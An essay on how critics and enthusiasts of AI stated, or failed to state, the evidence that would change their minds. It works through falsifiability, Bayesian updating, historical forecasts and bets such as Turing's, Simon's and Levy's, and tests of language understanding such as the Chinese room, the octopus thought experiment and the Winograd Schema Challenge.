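# Stated conditions for changing one's mind in AI capability debates, and whether they held

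## What counts as saying in advance what would change your mind?

Since research on artificial intelligence (AI) began in the 1950s, critics have said that machines would never do some of the things for which people need intelligence, such as proving theorems, holding a conversation or planning a journey, and enthusiasts have said that they soon would. Someone who makes such a claim gives a stated condition when they say beforehand what evidence would be enough to make them give it up or weaken it. Without a stated condition, it is hard to tell later whether the person learned anything from what happened.

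Most of the current argument concerns large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Engineers train a neural network to predict text, then train it further to give useful answers. Since 2024 companies have also sold reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes these as LLMs with an extra stage of training, usually on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that a computer can verify. Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

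In early 2022, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, claimed that a machine trained only on text would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it. He made this well-known claim in the *Yann LeCun* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. Everyone knows that the object will move, but LeCun believed that no text in the world explains this, so even "your GPT 5000 or whatever it is" would never learn it.

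LeCun's claim is better than most of its type because it comes with an example and a reason. But if a chatbot answers the question correctly, he could either accept that he was wrong or explain the result away. He could reply that the chatbot had trained on images as well as text, that one right answer might be luck, or that real knowledge of physics means predicting what happens in front of a camera. He could also point out that a transcript of the podcast is on the web, so a text explaining the matter now exists. Some of these replies would be fair, but he would be choosing among them after seeing the answer.

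### Four kinds of claim

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific claim must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would conflict with it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives two examples. Nobody can show that "unicorns exist" is false, since there may always be a unicorn somewhere else. A single black swan refutes "all swans are white", though nobody can conclusively verify it.

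One machine that does X is enough to refute the claim "No machine will ever do X." But a failure this year doesn't refute "Machines will one day do X," because a machine could still succeed later. Critics who say "never" therefore risk being refuted, a risk enthusiasts don't take until they add a date.

How much a critic risks by saying that AI will never do something depends on how broad the claim is. The broadest claims cover every possible machine. Meyer (2018), in *A Popperian Falsification of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that AI programs are ordinary programs in which people express their own ideas, and are not intelligent. A single intelligent machine would refute him, if observers could agree that it was intelligent. His prediction about chess was easier to observe. He expected more and more of the best players to become able to beat computers, because the number of possible positions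 would overwhelm the programs. Chess programs have since pulled further ahead, but he had set no date, and his main thesis hardly depended on the prediction. He had already adopted Garry Kasparov's explanation of losing to the program Deep Blue in 1997, that a group of chess masters with a good analysis tool had beaten him. If computer victories are credited to people in this way, it is hard to see which one could count against Meyer.

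LeCun's "never" is narrower, because he expects machines to match people eventually by another route. In May 2024, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Chief Says Large Language Models Will Not Reach Human Intelligence*, he told the *Financial Times* that LLMs would never reason and plan as people do. He still wanted a different approach in April 2026, when Brown University (2026) reported that he called for systems that predict how the world will change after an action. One LLM that plans as well as a person would refute his claim about LLMs, so people can disagree about what counts as an LLM. At the CES trade fair in January 2025, he ruled out "autoregressive LLMs, the type that we know today", according to PYMNTS's *Meta Chief AI Scientist Slams Quest for Human-Level Intelligence*. (Autoregressive models produce text one piece at a time, each piece depending on those before it.) Reasoning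 models are autoregressive too, but they have also learned from rewards. If one plans well, an enthusiast can count it as an LLM, while LeCun can reply that it needed more than text prediction.

Forecasts with dates are easier to refute because people know when to check them. In *Three years on, ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, Marcus recalls Elon Musk's guess that AI would be "smarter than any one human" by the end of 2025. That guess had a deadline, but "smarter" was left undefined, so it was unclear exactly what to check.

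The most modest claim is that a current system fails a particular example. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of LLMs, made several such claims about GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. For example, when given a sentence about growing up in Mykonos, GPT-2 continued that the speaker was fluent in Creole. Such a claim remains true even if a later model passes the test, and only a mistake in the report of the test could refute it. It also supports very little by itself. Marcus went further, calling GPT-2 a "monumental experiment in Locke's hypothesis", the idea that a mind starts blank and learns everything from experience, and saying that so far the experiment had failed. *My Bet*, the Astral Codex Ten blog post that quotes him, responded by putting the same questions to the newer GPT-3.

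People still often generalize from one failure to a whole class of systems. *Semantic Deception* (2025) reports that LLMs struggled with disguised addition problems, and attributes this to "the nature of LLMs". That conclusion assumes that later LLMs will fail in the same way, which could be stated as a forecast. Such generalizations can fail even among existing models. *Position* (2025) argues that findings about base LLMs, which have only learned to predict text, may not hold for models that have also learned to follow instructions.

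### Blaming the test

In Popper's logic, as the encyclopedia entry *Falsifiability* sets it out, if a hypothesis H implies an observation O, and O turns out to be false, then H is false. The physicist Pierre Duhem and later the philosopher W. V. O. Quine pointed out that a hypothesis almost never implies an observation by itself. It does so together with auxiliary assumptions, for example that the instruments work and that nothing else is interfering. A failed prediction therefore shows that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which.

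The standard cases come from astronomy. When Uranus departed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that they knew all the planets. They calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to that spot. Mercury's orbit was also slightly off, and astronomers again proposed an unknown planet, but nobody ever found it. In 1915 Einstein explained the discrepancy with a new theory of gravity.

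Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who worked alongside Popper in London, used such histories to develop a way to tell good repairs from bad ones. He called a repair progressive if the repaired theory makes new predictions and some of them come true. If the repair only accommodates the latest contrary evidence, he called the theory degenerating. Proposing Neptune passes this test, while proposing an extra planet near Mercury was a reasonable guess that failed it.

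In arguments about LLMs, the assumption people usually doubt is that the test measured the right thing. Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, which is what a system does on a test, from competence, the underlying ability that the test should reveal. The distinction goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky, and Firestone (2020) applied it to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. Millière and Rathkopf illustrate it with two students, one who passes by cheating and one who knows the material but fails from nerves. They complain that researchers apply the distinction to LLMs almost entirely to explain away success. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) names two opposite errors, anthropomorphism (seeing human abilities too readily) and anthropodenial (dismissing an ability because the machine does not show it in a human way).

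Earlier LLMs often miscounted the letters in "strawberry", and people took this as proof that the models could not reason. But software cuts text into chunks called tokens before an LLM receives it, so the model does not receive individual letters. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) gives "str", "aw" and "berry" as a possible division. On this account, the failure comes more from how the model receives text than from poor reasoning. This explanation could be an excuse, but Lakatos's question offers a quick way to check. If tokens cause the failure, the same model should count better when someone types the letters with spaces between them, and it should not have similar trouble with puzzles that do not involve spelling.

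One case that Millière and Rathkopf describe is a complete example of a progressive repair. One team found that people beat language models at matching subjects to verbs in deeply nested sentences. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. He attributed the gap to this difference, which implied that a few examples in the prompt should close it. They did, and the models also matched or beat people on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had faced.

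Critics also repair their claims, usually by suggesting that the model had already seen the answers. Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, takes this furthest, arguing that "LLMs reason" is not a refutable claim as long as companies keep their training data private, because nobody can check whether the data already contained a result in other words. He wants researchers to publish the training code, a searchable copy of the data, the model and the full transcript. No major commercial LLM comes with such data, so for now nearly all the evidence cannot meet his standard. He also mentions a more practical test, comparing how models do on older and newly derived knowledge. If they are only recalling, they should do worse on the new knowledge. The recall explanation is also harder to believe when specialists had sought the result for decades without finding it.

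### The parts of a usable condition

In *The Inconsistency Critique*, Petruzella (2025) asks people who deny that AI systems have inner states, "What would you accept as evidence that you are wrong?" He distinguishes sceptics who can answer from those who raise a new objection whenever someone meets the last one. His subject is feelings and consciousness, where evidence is scarce. Abilities such as planning or arithmetic are easier to test, so sceptics about those have less excuse for having no answer.

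A usable answer has six parts. The right-hand column below completes LeCun's example with invented details.

| Part | What it settles | The pushed table, completed |
|---|---|---|
| Task | What the system has to do | Answer written questions about objects resting on things that move |
| Threshold | How well, and how reliably | 95 of 100 right, each in three different wordings |
| Systems allowed | Design, training data, tools, computing time | Any model trained on text alone, with unlimited time |
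| Date | When people will look | Any time before the end of 2027 |
| Judge | Who writes the questions and scores the answers | A physics teacher whom both sides accept, who keeps the questions private |
| Concession | What the claimant will then give up | "Text does not contain enough to learn simple physics" |

Each part rules out one reply LeCun could have made. Using several wordings guards against luck and addresses a complaint in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) that a model may solve a word problem in one phrasing and struggle with it in another. The threshold needs a check against real people to avoid what Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, calls anthropofabulation, the bias of scoring machines against an inflated idea of what humans can do. Computing time belongs in the rules because the same reasoning model can fail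 a problem when given little time and solve it when given more. Private questions guard against leaks, which is why the 2024 test Simple Bench, described by its creator in Freethink, keeps most of its questions hidden.

A deadline tests an impossibility claim differently from a forecast. If no system passes by the end of 2027, any forecast of a pass by then will be wrong, but LeCun's "never" will have survived a test without being proven.

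Judges matter most when the task involves taste. A reader's comment on Astral Codex Ten describes a bet with Marcus on whether AI will produce a "Pulitzer-caliber" book, or something of similar standing, by the end of 2027. Two honest people could read the same novel and disagree about whether it qualifies, so bettors need resolution criteria, the written rules a judge uses to settle the bet.

The concession is the easiest part to leave out. A critic can admit that a machine passed a test but add that the task never needed intelligence. This common response is called the AI effect. A critic can also replace a test honestly, if its flaw would have undermined a pass by anyone, human or machine.

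### How far should one result move someone?

Even a complete condition rarely settles a question. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much a result should change someone's belief.

Take a critic who is 80% sure that LLMs cannot plan. She agrees to a planning test and expects a model that cannot plan to pass it with probability 0.1, through luck or some shortcut. A model that can plan would pass with probability 0.7. The model passes. There were two ways for that to happen: it cannot plan and passed anyway (0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08), or it can plan and passed (0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14). Her new probability that LLMs cannot plan is the first as a share of both:

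0.08 / (0.08 + 0.14) ≈ 0.36

She has gone from 80% to 36%, and now thinks it more likely than not that LLMs can plan. Then she learns that the answers had leaked onto the web before the model's training. A model that cannot plan could now pass by recall, so she raises the 0.1 to 0.5:

0.40 / (0.40 + 0.14) ≈ 0.74

The same pass now takes her only from 80% to 74%. If she thinks there is an even chance that the answers leaked, the 0.1 becomes 0.3 and she ends at 63%. These smaller changes are reasonable, because how far a pass should move her depends on how much more likely it is from a model with the ability than from one without. A pass was seven times more likely in the clean test, but only 1.4 times after the leak.

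When the model fails, an enthusiast has the same reason to look for flaws in the test. Suppose he puts the chance that LLMs cannot plan at 20%. With the original numbers, a failure should raise that to 43%. If he can show that the instructions were so confusing that even a capable model would have failed 70% of the time, it rises only to 24%. Both the critic who looks for leaks after a pass and the enthusiast who looks for bad prompts after a failure may be right about the facts, but each has a reason to look only when the result counts against his view.

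They can avoid much of this by agreeing, before anyone runs the test, on the 0.1 and the 0.7 and on what they will do if they find a leak. They can do so without agreeing about LLMs. After a clean pass, the critic would put the probability against planning at 36% and the enthusiast would put it at about 3%, but both would have lowered their odds against it by a factor of seven.

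## What did critics and enthusiasts commit themselves to before 2000?

### Turing's forecast and his list

Turing (1950) made one of the earliest and most precise forecasts. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator types questions to two hidden players, a person and a machine, and tries to work out which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. The machine would therefore have to fool interrogators at least 30% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they were guessing.

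Turing was at first content with chess as a test. According to Gonçalves's *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025), two critics, Geoffrey Jefferson and Michael Polanyi, objected in 1949 that chess was bound by rules and said that a thinking machine would have to master language. They asked for this harder test before any program played chess well, and Turing accepted it. Gonçalves holds that only recent LLMs have passed, more than seventy years after Turing's forecast, which makes the forecast over twenty years too early.

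Turing also listed things that people said no machine would ever do: be kind, have a sense of humour, make mistakes, fall in love, enjoy strawberries and cream, learn from experience, use words properly or do something really new. People rarely gave reasons for these claims, and he thought they were generalizing from the machines they had seen, which were ugly, did one narrow job each and were useless for a slightly different one. He compared these people to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He put many of the limits down to how little the machines of his day could store.

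Some items on the list, such as learning from experience, are easy to test, but others, such as enjoying strawberries, are not. Turing expected that if someone explained how a machine could do one of these things, listeners would dismiss the method as "really rather base". This reaction is now called the AI effect, and Turing described it before the field of AI had a name.

### Ten years, twenty years, a generation

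In November 1957 Herbert Simon gave a banquet speech that he had written with Allen Newell. They had recently helped to create the Logic Theorist, a program that found proofs in elementary logic. The published speech, Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, made four predictions for the next ten years, which Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints:

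- A computer would be world chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition".
- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them.

The chess prediction was about thirty years too early. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in May 1997. Deep Blue never held the title, but the prediction made an exception for rules that barred computers from competing.

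The theorem prediction is harder to date, because readers can disagree about what "important" and "discover" mean. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for about sixty years. If that proof counts, the prediction came true 29 years late. On a strict reading of "discover" it would not count, because a person had thought of the conjecture.

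The other two predictions were too vague to score. Simon and Newell did not say which critics would judge the music, and Simon told his audience that a "competent judge" already found one computer's compositions interesting. The psychology prediction, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote in full, also allows for "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs", which a generous reader could take to cover a great many theories.

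Simon later admitted his mistake about chess. He spoke to the *New York Times* in February 1996, after Deep Blue had won a game against Kasparov but lost their first match, and The Spokesman-Review ran the report as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. Simon had expected programs to catch up with people by considering only selected moves, and had not understood that they would do it by brute force, examining enormous numbers of positions. But Deep Blue also discarded useless moves without searching them, and Simon was willing to call what it did thinking.

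In 1965, with two years left on the chess prediction, he made a much broader forecast, writing that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. He gave a clear date, 1985, but no way to test the claim. Machines still could not do every human job in 2026.

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved. If a generation is 25 or 30 years, the deadline fell in the 1990s, when no program came close to general intelligence. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he later said the magazine had misquoted him. Even if the chatbots of 2023 have that level of intelligence, they arrived 45 years after 1978, the latest date in the forecast.

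### What had Dreyfus claimed?

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher then at MIT, became the best-known critic of these forecasts. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, his 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, he reported that no existing program could yet play even amateur chess, and that a ten-year-old beginner had beaten an early one.

Dreyfus also made an argument about what programs could become, summarized in *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (Chauvet, 2018). He saw a pattern of "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties" in translation, game playing and other areas, and thought the difficulties would last. He denied that people follow the same elementary steps as a program when they pick out what is essential, use cues they are barely aware of and take account of context. He divided intelligent activities into four classes and thought AI research should concentrate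 on one, simple formal problems. Chess and Go belonged to a harder class, where he expected work to succeed only with a different type of computer.

In 1967 Dreyfus played Mac Hack, a chess program written at MIT, and lost. AI researchers enjoyed this because they thought he had said computers could not play chess. He replied that he had described only the programs of 1965.

Dreyfus was right about that passage. But his argument about classes also implied that ordinary digital computers would not become very good at chess. Beating an amateur hardly tests that claim, but Deep Blue is strong evidence against it. The dispute went on for decades. In 1998 The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue* mentioned Dreyfus in noting that strong chess computers had seemed impossible to some experts.

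Dreyfus's 1972 book, *What Computers Can't Do*, argued that intelligence depends on having a body, being in a situation and possessing skills that nobody can write down as rules. LLMs are evidence against him if he was ruling out intelligence in any digital computer, but not if he was ruling it out only in programs built from hand-written rules, because neural networks learn from examples. The second reading has some support, since in 1988, as Chauvet notes, Dreyfus and his brother Stuart defended the ideas behind neural networks against the rule-based approach. He attached no date to the general argument and gave no test that would decide between the two readings.

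### Levy's bet

In August 1968, David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, bet £500 that no computer program would beat him within ten years. He was at a party during an AI workshop in Edinburgh, where he had beaten John McCarthy, a leading AI researcher from Stanford, in a friendly game. McCarthy said that a program would beat Levy within ten years, which Levy thought was nonsense. McCarthy and their host, Donald Michie, each took half the bet. *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) puts the £500 at $1,250 in the money of the time.

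Levy was earning £895 a year, he recalls in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), and the stakes kept growing. Seymour Papert of MIT wanted to bet that it would take only five years. Levy said that would be unfair to Papert and gave him ten, for £250. Edward Kozdrowicki, who worked on a chess program called COKO, added another £250. Around 1974 Michie doubled his share, bringing the total to £1,250, and also bet that he would have helped develop the winning program.

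If no program had beaten Levy by the end of August 1978, he would collect. Nobody wrote this down.

The deciding match took place in Toronto against Chess 4.7, a program from Northwestern University. Levy played quiet moves whose purpose lay further ahead than the program could search. He nearly lost the first game before drawing it, then won the next two. With a comfortable lead, he experimented with sharp, tactical chess in the fourth game, and the program beat him. He went back to quiet moves in the fifth game and won it, taking the match 3½ to 1½.

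The unwritten terms could have caused trouble with less friendly opponents. The Chessprogramming wiki's *David Levy* describes the bet as being about a tournament match, but Levy's own accounts mention only a program that could beat him, and one had just beaten him in a game. The match also started on 26 August and ran into September, past the deadline. McCarthy, Michie and Papert paid promptly, but Kozdrowicki never did.

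McCarthy sent a letter with his cheque, saying that he did not mind losing. He had expected an intelligent program to beat Levy, and he was sorry that the real progress had come from brute force. McCarthy was an enthusiast, but his reaction is an example of the AI effect. If Chess 4.7 had beaten Levy, McCarthy would have won the bet through a program he did not consider intelligent.

Levy had changed his mind while he was still winning. In 1973 he had guessed that no program would gain the title of International Master, the rank below grandmaster, before 2000, and that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. By 1979 he was "absolutely sure" that a computer would become champion, according to an *Omni* interview in Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*. He gave two reasons. At a 1974 tournament, a program had given up a piece for a better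 position after he told the audience that he would be very surprised if it did. He also expected computers to become at least a hundred thousand times faster within a decade.

Levy won another five-year bet, for $1,000, by beating the program Cray Blitz in 1984. He then stopped betting, and he and *Omni* offered $5,000 to the first team whose program could beat him. Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, won the prize in December 1989 by beating him 4–0, the score he had predicted. The betting odds had strongly favoured Levy, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Levy versus Deep Thought 1989*.

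Levy's most carefully specified bet was about the endgame in which one side has a rook and a pawn and the other only a rook. In 1974 he bet the programmers of CHAOS $100 that within a year they could not make a computer play it perfectly for both sides. They paid up, admitting that they had not managed to start. In 1977 he made a similar bet with Vladimir Arlazarov, who worked on the Soviet program Kaissa, staking Scotch whisky against vodka. This time they named an arbiter, the endgame expert Yuri Averbakh. Levy lost about a year later and owed a case of Scotch.

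The computer scientist Ken Thompson was also in the bar in 1974. He remembers Levy saying that a computer would never play this endgame, while Levy remembers giving the programmers a year. Without a written record, it is hard to know which claim Levy made.

### Hofstadter changes his mind twice

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program that only played chess would be able to beat everyone. A program might one day do so, but it would be a general intelligence, as temperamental as a person, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. The psychologist and chess master Eliot Hearst had persuaded him that the best players rely on recognizing patterns and concepts, which the programs of the time could not do. Hofstadter set no date, but a single chess-only program that could beat everyone would refute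 his prediction.

Deep Blue was such a program. Hofstadter gave his best-known reaction to it in February 1996, after it had won only one game, though people often connect the remark with the 1997 match. "I used to think chess required thought," he told the *New York Times*, adding that he now realized it didn't.

Hofstadter had claimed in 1979 that mastering chess would require general intelligence. Deep Blue mastered chess without it, so although his response looks like the AI effect, he gave up exactly the claim that the evidence refuted. His response was weaker on the other arts. In 1979 he had grouped chess with music and literature as a creative activity. In 1996, The Spokesman-Review reports, he moved chess out of that group and said that music and writing need a soul. His mistake about chess gave him some reason to be less sure about music. A composition program called EMI later shook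 him badly, when many listeners at a leading music school mistook its imitation of Chopin for real Chopin.

After the first match, Davis wrote in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that events had "thoroughly disproved" Hofstadter's prediction. But he argued that Hofstadter was right about something deeper, because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game and working out where the program was weak. Davis added that this point would stand even if the next program won. The next program did win, and although Davis's view of human reasoning may still be right, chess no longer supports it.

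Hofstadter also dismissed language models at first. He asked GPT-3, released in 2020, a series of silly questions, got silly answers, and concluded that there were "no concepts" behind them, according to the forum post *Douglas Hofstadter concerned about AI xrisk*. By June 2023, when the podcaster Amy Jo Kim interviewed him for *Doug Hofstadter*, he had largely reversed his view, and he said some of his core beliefs were "collapsing". He had once expected anything close to a human mind to take hundreds of years. But computers had succeeded at chess, then Go, then translation, and now chatbots were answering difficult questions and writing poetry.

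He now thought that chatbots used words with meaning, and therefore had ideas, did some thinking and had some degree of consciousness. He still saw them make terrible mistakes. ChatGPT had offered him a proof that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, which fails for n = 1. The design of LLMs surprised him as well, because signals pass through the network in only one direction, and he would never have expected such a network to produce anything deep. (Because LLMs are autoregressive, the whole process is less one-way than the network.)

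Hofstadter changed his mind without having said in advance what a chatbot would have to do to persuade him, so there is no way to tell which piece of evidence did it, or whether he moved too far. In 1979 he had imagined one program that could beat everyone at chess and also talk about poetry, but that had not come true. Deep Blue could only play chess, and the chatbots of 2023 were much better at talking about poetry than at chess.

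### Which claims had a date, a task and a judge?

| Claim | Date | Task | Judge | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | About 2000 | Five-minute imitation game | Average interrogators | Over 20 years late |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | 1967 | Become chess champion | Rules of chess | 30 years late |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | 1967 | Prove an important new theorem | None | At least 29 years late |
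| Simon, 1965 | 1985 | Any work a man can do | None | Unmet in 2026 |
| Minsky, 1967 | "A generation" | Substantially solve AI | None | Unmet in the 1990s |
| Dreyfus, 1965 and 1972 | None | None for the general argument | None | Still disputed |
| Levy, 1968 | August 1978 | Beat Levy at chess | Rules of chess | Levy won |
| Levy, 1977 | About a year | Play one endgame perfectly | Yuri Averbakh | Levy lost |
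| Hofstadter, 1979 | None | Beat anyone with a chess-only program | Rules of chess | Refuted in 1997 |
| Kasparov, 1988 | 2000 | Beat a grandmaster | Rules of chess | Refuted in 1988 |

According to Scientific American (1990), Kasparov said "No way" when asked at a January 1988 press conference whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000. Ten months later, Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen. Computer scientists could be too cautious as well. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) admits telling his students after the 1996 match that computers would need many years to challenge the best players, but they needed only about one.

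The enthusiasts in the table expected success decades too soon, and several sceptics who made forecasts about chess expected it too late. These predictions are not a fair sample, because people repeat the ones that went spectacularly wrong. Levy's 1968 bet was sensible and he won it, but few people would remember it if he had not staked more than half a year's salary.

Chess is over-represented because its rules settle who won, though not what a win shows about intelligence. In 1996 Simon said that Deep Blue was thinking, the philosopher John Searle compared it to a pocket calculator, and Hofstadter decided that chess did not require thought. Of the three, only Hofstadter had published a guess about what kind of program it would take to win at chess.

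## Were claims that machines do not understand language testable?

There are no rules for deciding whether a machine understands a sentence, as there are for deciding who won a game of chess. The claim that machines lack understanding is testable if understanding shows in what they write, because a good enough conversation could then refute it. If understanding is something the writing cannot show, no conversation could refute the claim. Critics have taken both positions, and some have moved from one to the other.

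### A room where the answers are always right

In 1980 John Searle took the second position. He imagined himself, knowing no Chinese, in a room with a book of English rules for matching Chinese symbols to one another. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the rules to return answers so good that they take him for a native speaker, yet he understands nothing. Searle argued that a computer running a program does no more than he does in the room, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

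Many critics replied that the man is only one part, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still know no Chinese. Searle's opponents say that a second mind could be at work in the man's head without his knowing, or that intuition is a poor guide to an unimaginably large rulebook.

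Searle openly assumed from the outset that the machine behaved perfectly, so a chatbot's transcripts, whether good or bad, are not evidence about his argument. People can still attack his reasoning. He accepted that a machine could think, because he thought the brain was a kind of machine and that another machine with the same causal powers could think too.

### The octopus and the bear

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a claim that resembles Searle's but is more open to refutation. By "form" they mean the observable marks or sounds of language. By "meaning" they mean the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, which is usually about something outside language. They define understanding as working out the intention from the expression. A language model, which they define as any system trained only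 to predict strings of text, is trained on expressions without the intentions behind them. They concluded that it could not learn those intentions from any amount of text.

They illustrated this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and message each other through an undersea cable. An octopus that is brilliant at spotting statistical patterns taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land. After listening for a long time, it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

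Small talk goes well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that when A mentioned ropes and nails. A is satisfied, but only because she makes sense of the reply herself. Finally, a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks, and the octopus has nothing useful to offer.

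In Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, no conversation can reveal the lack of understanding, but Bender and Koller's octopus, which has learned language only from its form, is eventually found out. They predicted that a system trained this way "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test", so a system's behaviour could count against their claim. They also gave GPT-2 the message that exposes the octopus, a plea for help from someone facing a bear. One completion recommended punching the bear with a stick and running to the store, and another offered "#YouCanDoIt". When they asked GPT-2 to continue "Three plus five equals", it gave seven, six, ten and five, and once no number. They judged the sum to be beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM".

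That last phrase is an impossibility claim with an example anyone can check, and the claim failed almost immediately. OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, a month before the conference where Bender and Koller presented their paper. The blogger Gwern Branwen tried the paper's prompts on it. Julian Michael, then a doctoral student, reported in *To Dissect an Octopus*, a long reply to the paper, that GPT-3 got the arithmetic right and, with some coaxing, produced reasonable advice about the bear. GPT-3 had learned only by predicting text, so no other kind of training could explain the result.

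Michael did not think this refuted the paper. He read the bear example as an illustration of what the octopus lacks rather than a test. Recalling standard advice about bears is easier than inventing a plan, and a system that needs careful prompting is not much help in an emergency. But he also thought the GPT-2 tests had been unfair. A system trained to continue web pages will give a likely continuation, which may be false, so a wrong answer doesn't show that it lacks the knowledge.

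Michael's reading makes the claim safer but much harder to test. Koller agreed that "unrestricted communication will eventually expose" a system that learned from form alone, but did not say how long the conversation might need to be. Like "unicorns exist", the claim that there is some test a model will fail is hard to disprove, because a model that has passed a thousand tests might still fail the next one.

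The paper does state one proper condition. Some translation systems learn from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated pairs. Bender and Koller wrote that if such systems became as accurate as those trained on translated pairs, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. In the next sentence they added that their conclusion could still stand, because accurate translation might turn out not to require understanding.

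Today's chatbots are a poor test of the original claim, because companies also train them on human ratings and often on images. Bender and Koller exempted systems that get information beyond form. They also allowed that the tests programmers include with their code, which pair inputs with outputs, could give a suitably equipped learner some grounding. But ordinary web text contains many similar pairs, such as exercises with answers. If those count as grounding, the argument may hold for the octopus in their thought experiment but apply to hardly any real model.

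Bender's view has not changed. She told Quanta Magazine (2025) that she and Koller had written the paper to end an argument on Twitter, which it did not do, and that she considers the shift to chatbots "a dead end". According to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), she said in a debate that it takes extraordinary evidence to show that LLMs understand, and that the data needed to check it must not be hidden. This partial condition excludes models with secret training data but does not specify what a model with public data would have to do. Researchers could test one such public model, OLMo, which the Allen Institute for AI has published. Her opponent, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, was no more specific. He said that understanding is "in the eye of the beholder" and that benchmarks do not show it.

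Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, held a view that was easier to prove wrong. In 2020 he tried to show his research group that GPT-3 was a party trick by giving it logic questions he expected it to fail. After several attempts, he told Quanta Magazine, he "had to fess up to the group" that it was much more than that.

### The trophy and the suitcase

Hector Levesque, a Canadian AI researcher, wanted a test that would not depend on anybody's impressions. Around 2010 he proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, named after a computer scientist whose thesis contained the first example. The best-known question comes from a pair of sentences:

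- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

In the Winograd Schema Challenge, a system has to say what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," "it" refers to the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small," "it" refers to the suitcase. Grammar doesn't show which is meant, so a reader seems to need to know that a thing fits inside another only if it is the smaller of the two.

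*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how the designers tried to block shortcuts. They excluded pairs like "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant/carcinogenic", since pills cannot be pregnant. They also excluded an example in which a racing car passes a school bus because it was going "so fast", since "racing car" and "fast" often occur together. Each test used one sentence from a pair, chosen at random, so a rule such as "pick the nearest noun" would be right half the time, no better than guessing. People were expected to score close to 100%.

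The test looked very hard for years. At a competition in 2016 no system did much better than chance, and the first to beat chance on the standard collection, in 2018, scored 57.1%, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023). Language models then did much better. Vid Kocijan, a graduate student, reached 72.5% in May 2019 by training one further on similar problems, and another team reached 90.1% that November. The designers had asked for a near-perfect score, which was a little higher, but they conceded that the challenge had been beaten.

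Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had helped to create the challenge, did not concede that the machines had common sense. With Kocijan, Marcus and others, they concluded that solving these sentences "is not a surrogate for the ability to do commonsense reasoning". It had proved hard to tell whether a given pair of sentences met the rules, for example because a word association may be rare in one collection of text and common in another.

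Others had predicted this outcome. In February 2011 Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the challenge would attract "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that would not address the problem of understanding. Two months later Ed Hovy, a language researcher, said a smart graduate student could probably solve it, which is more or less what happened. These warnings make the authors' later verdict more credible, because they show that the objection was raised before the challenge was solved.

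But the designers had heard the objection and still presented the challenge as a better test of understanding than Turing's. At a 2015 meeting that Michael attended, someone asked Morgenstern what it would mean if a statistical learning system passed. "Then the WSC is not the test we thought it was," she said. She deserves credit for answering before any system had passed. But her answer also meant that no result could count in such a system's favor, since failing would show that it lacked common sense and passing would only show that the test was bad.

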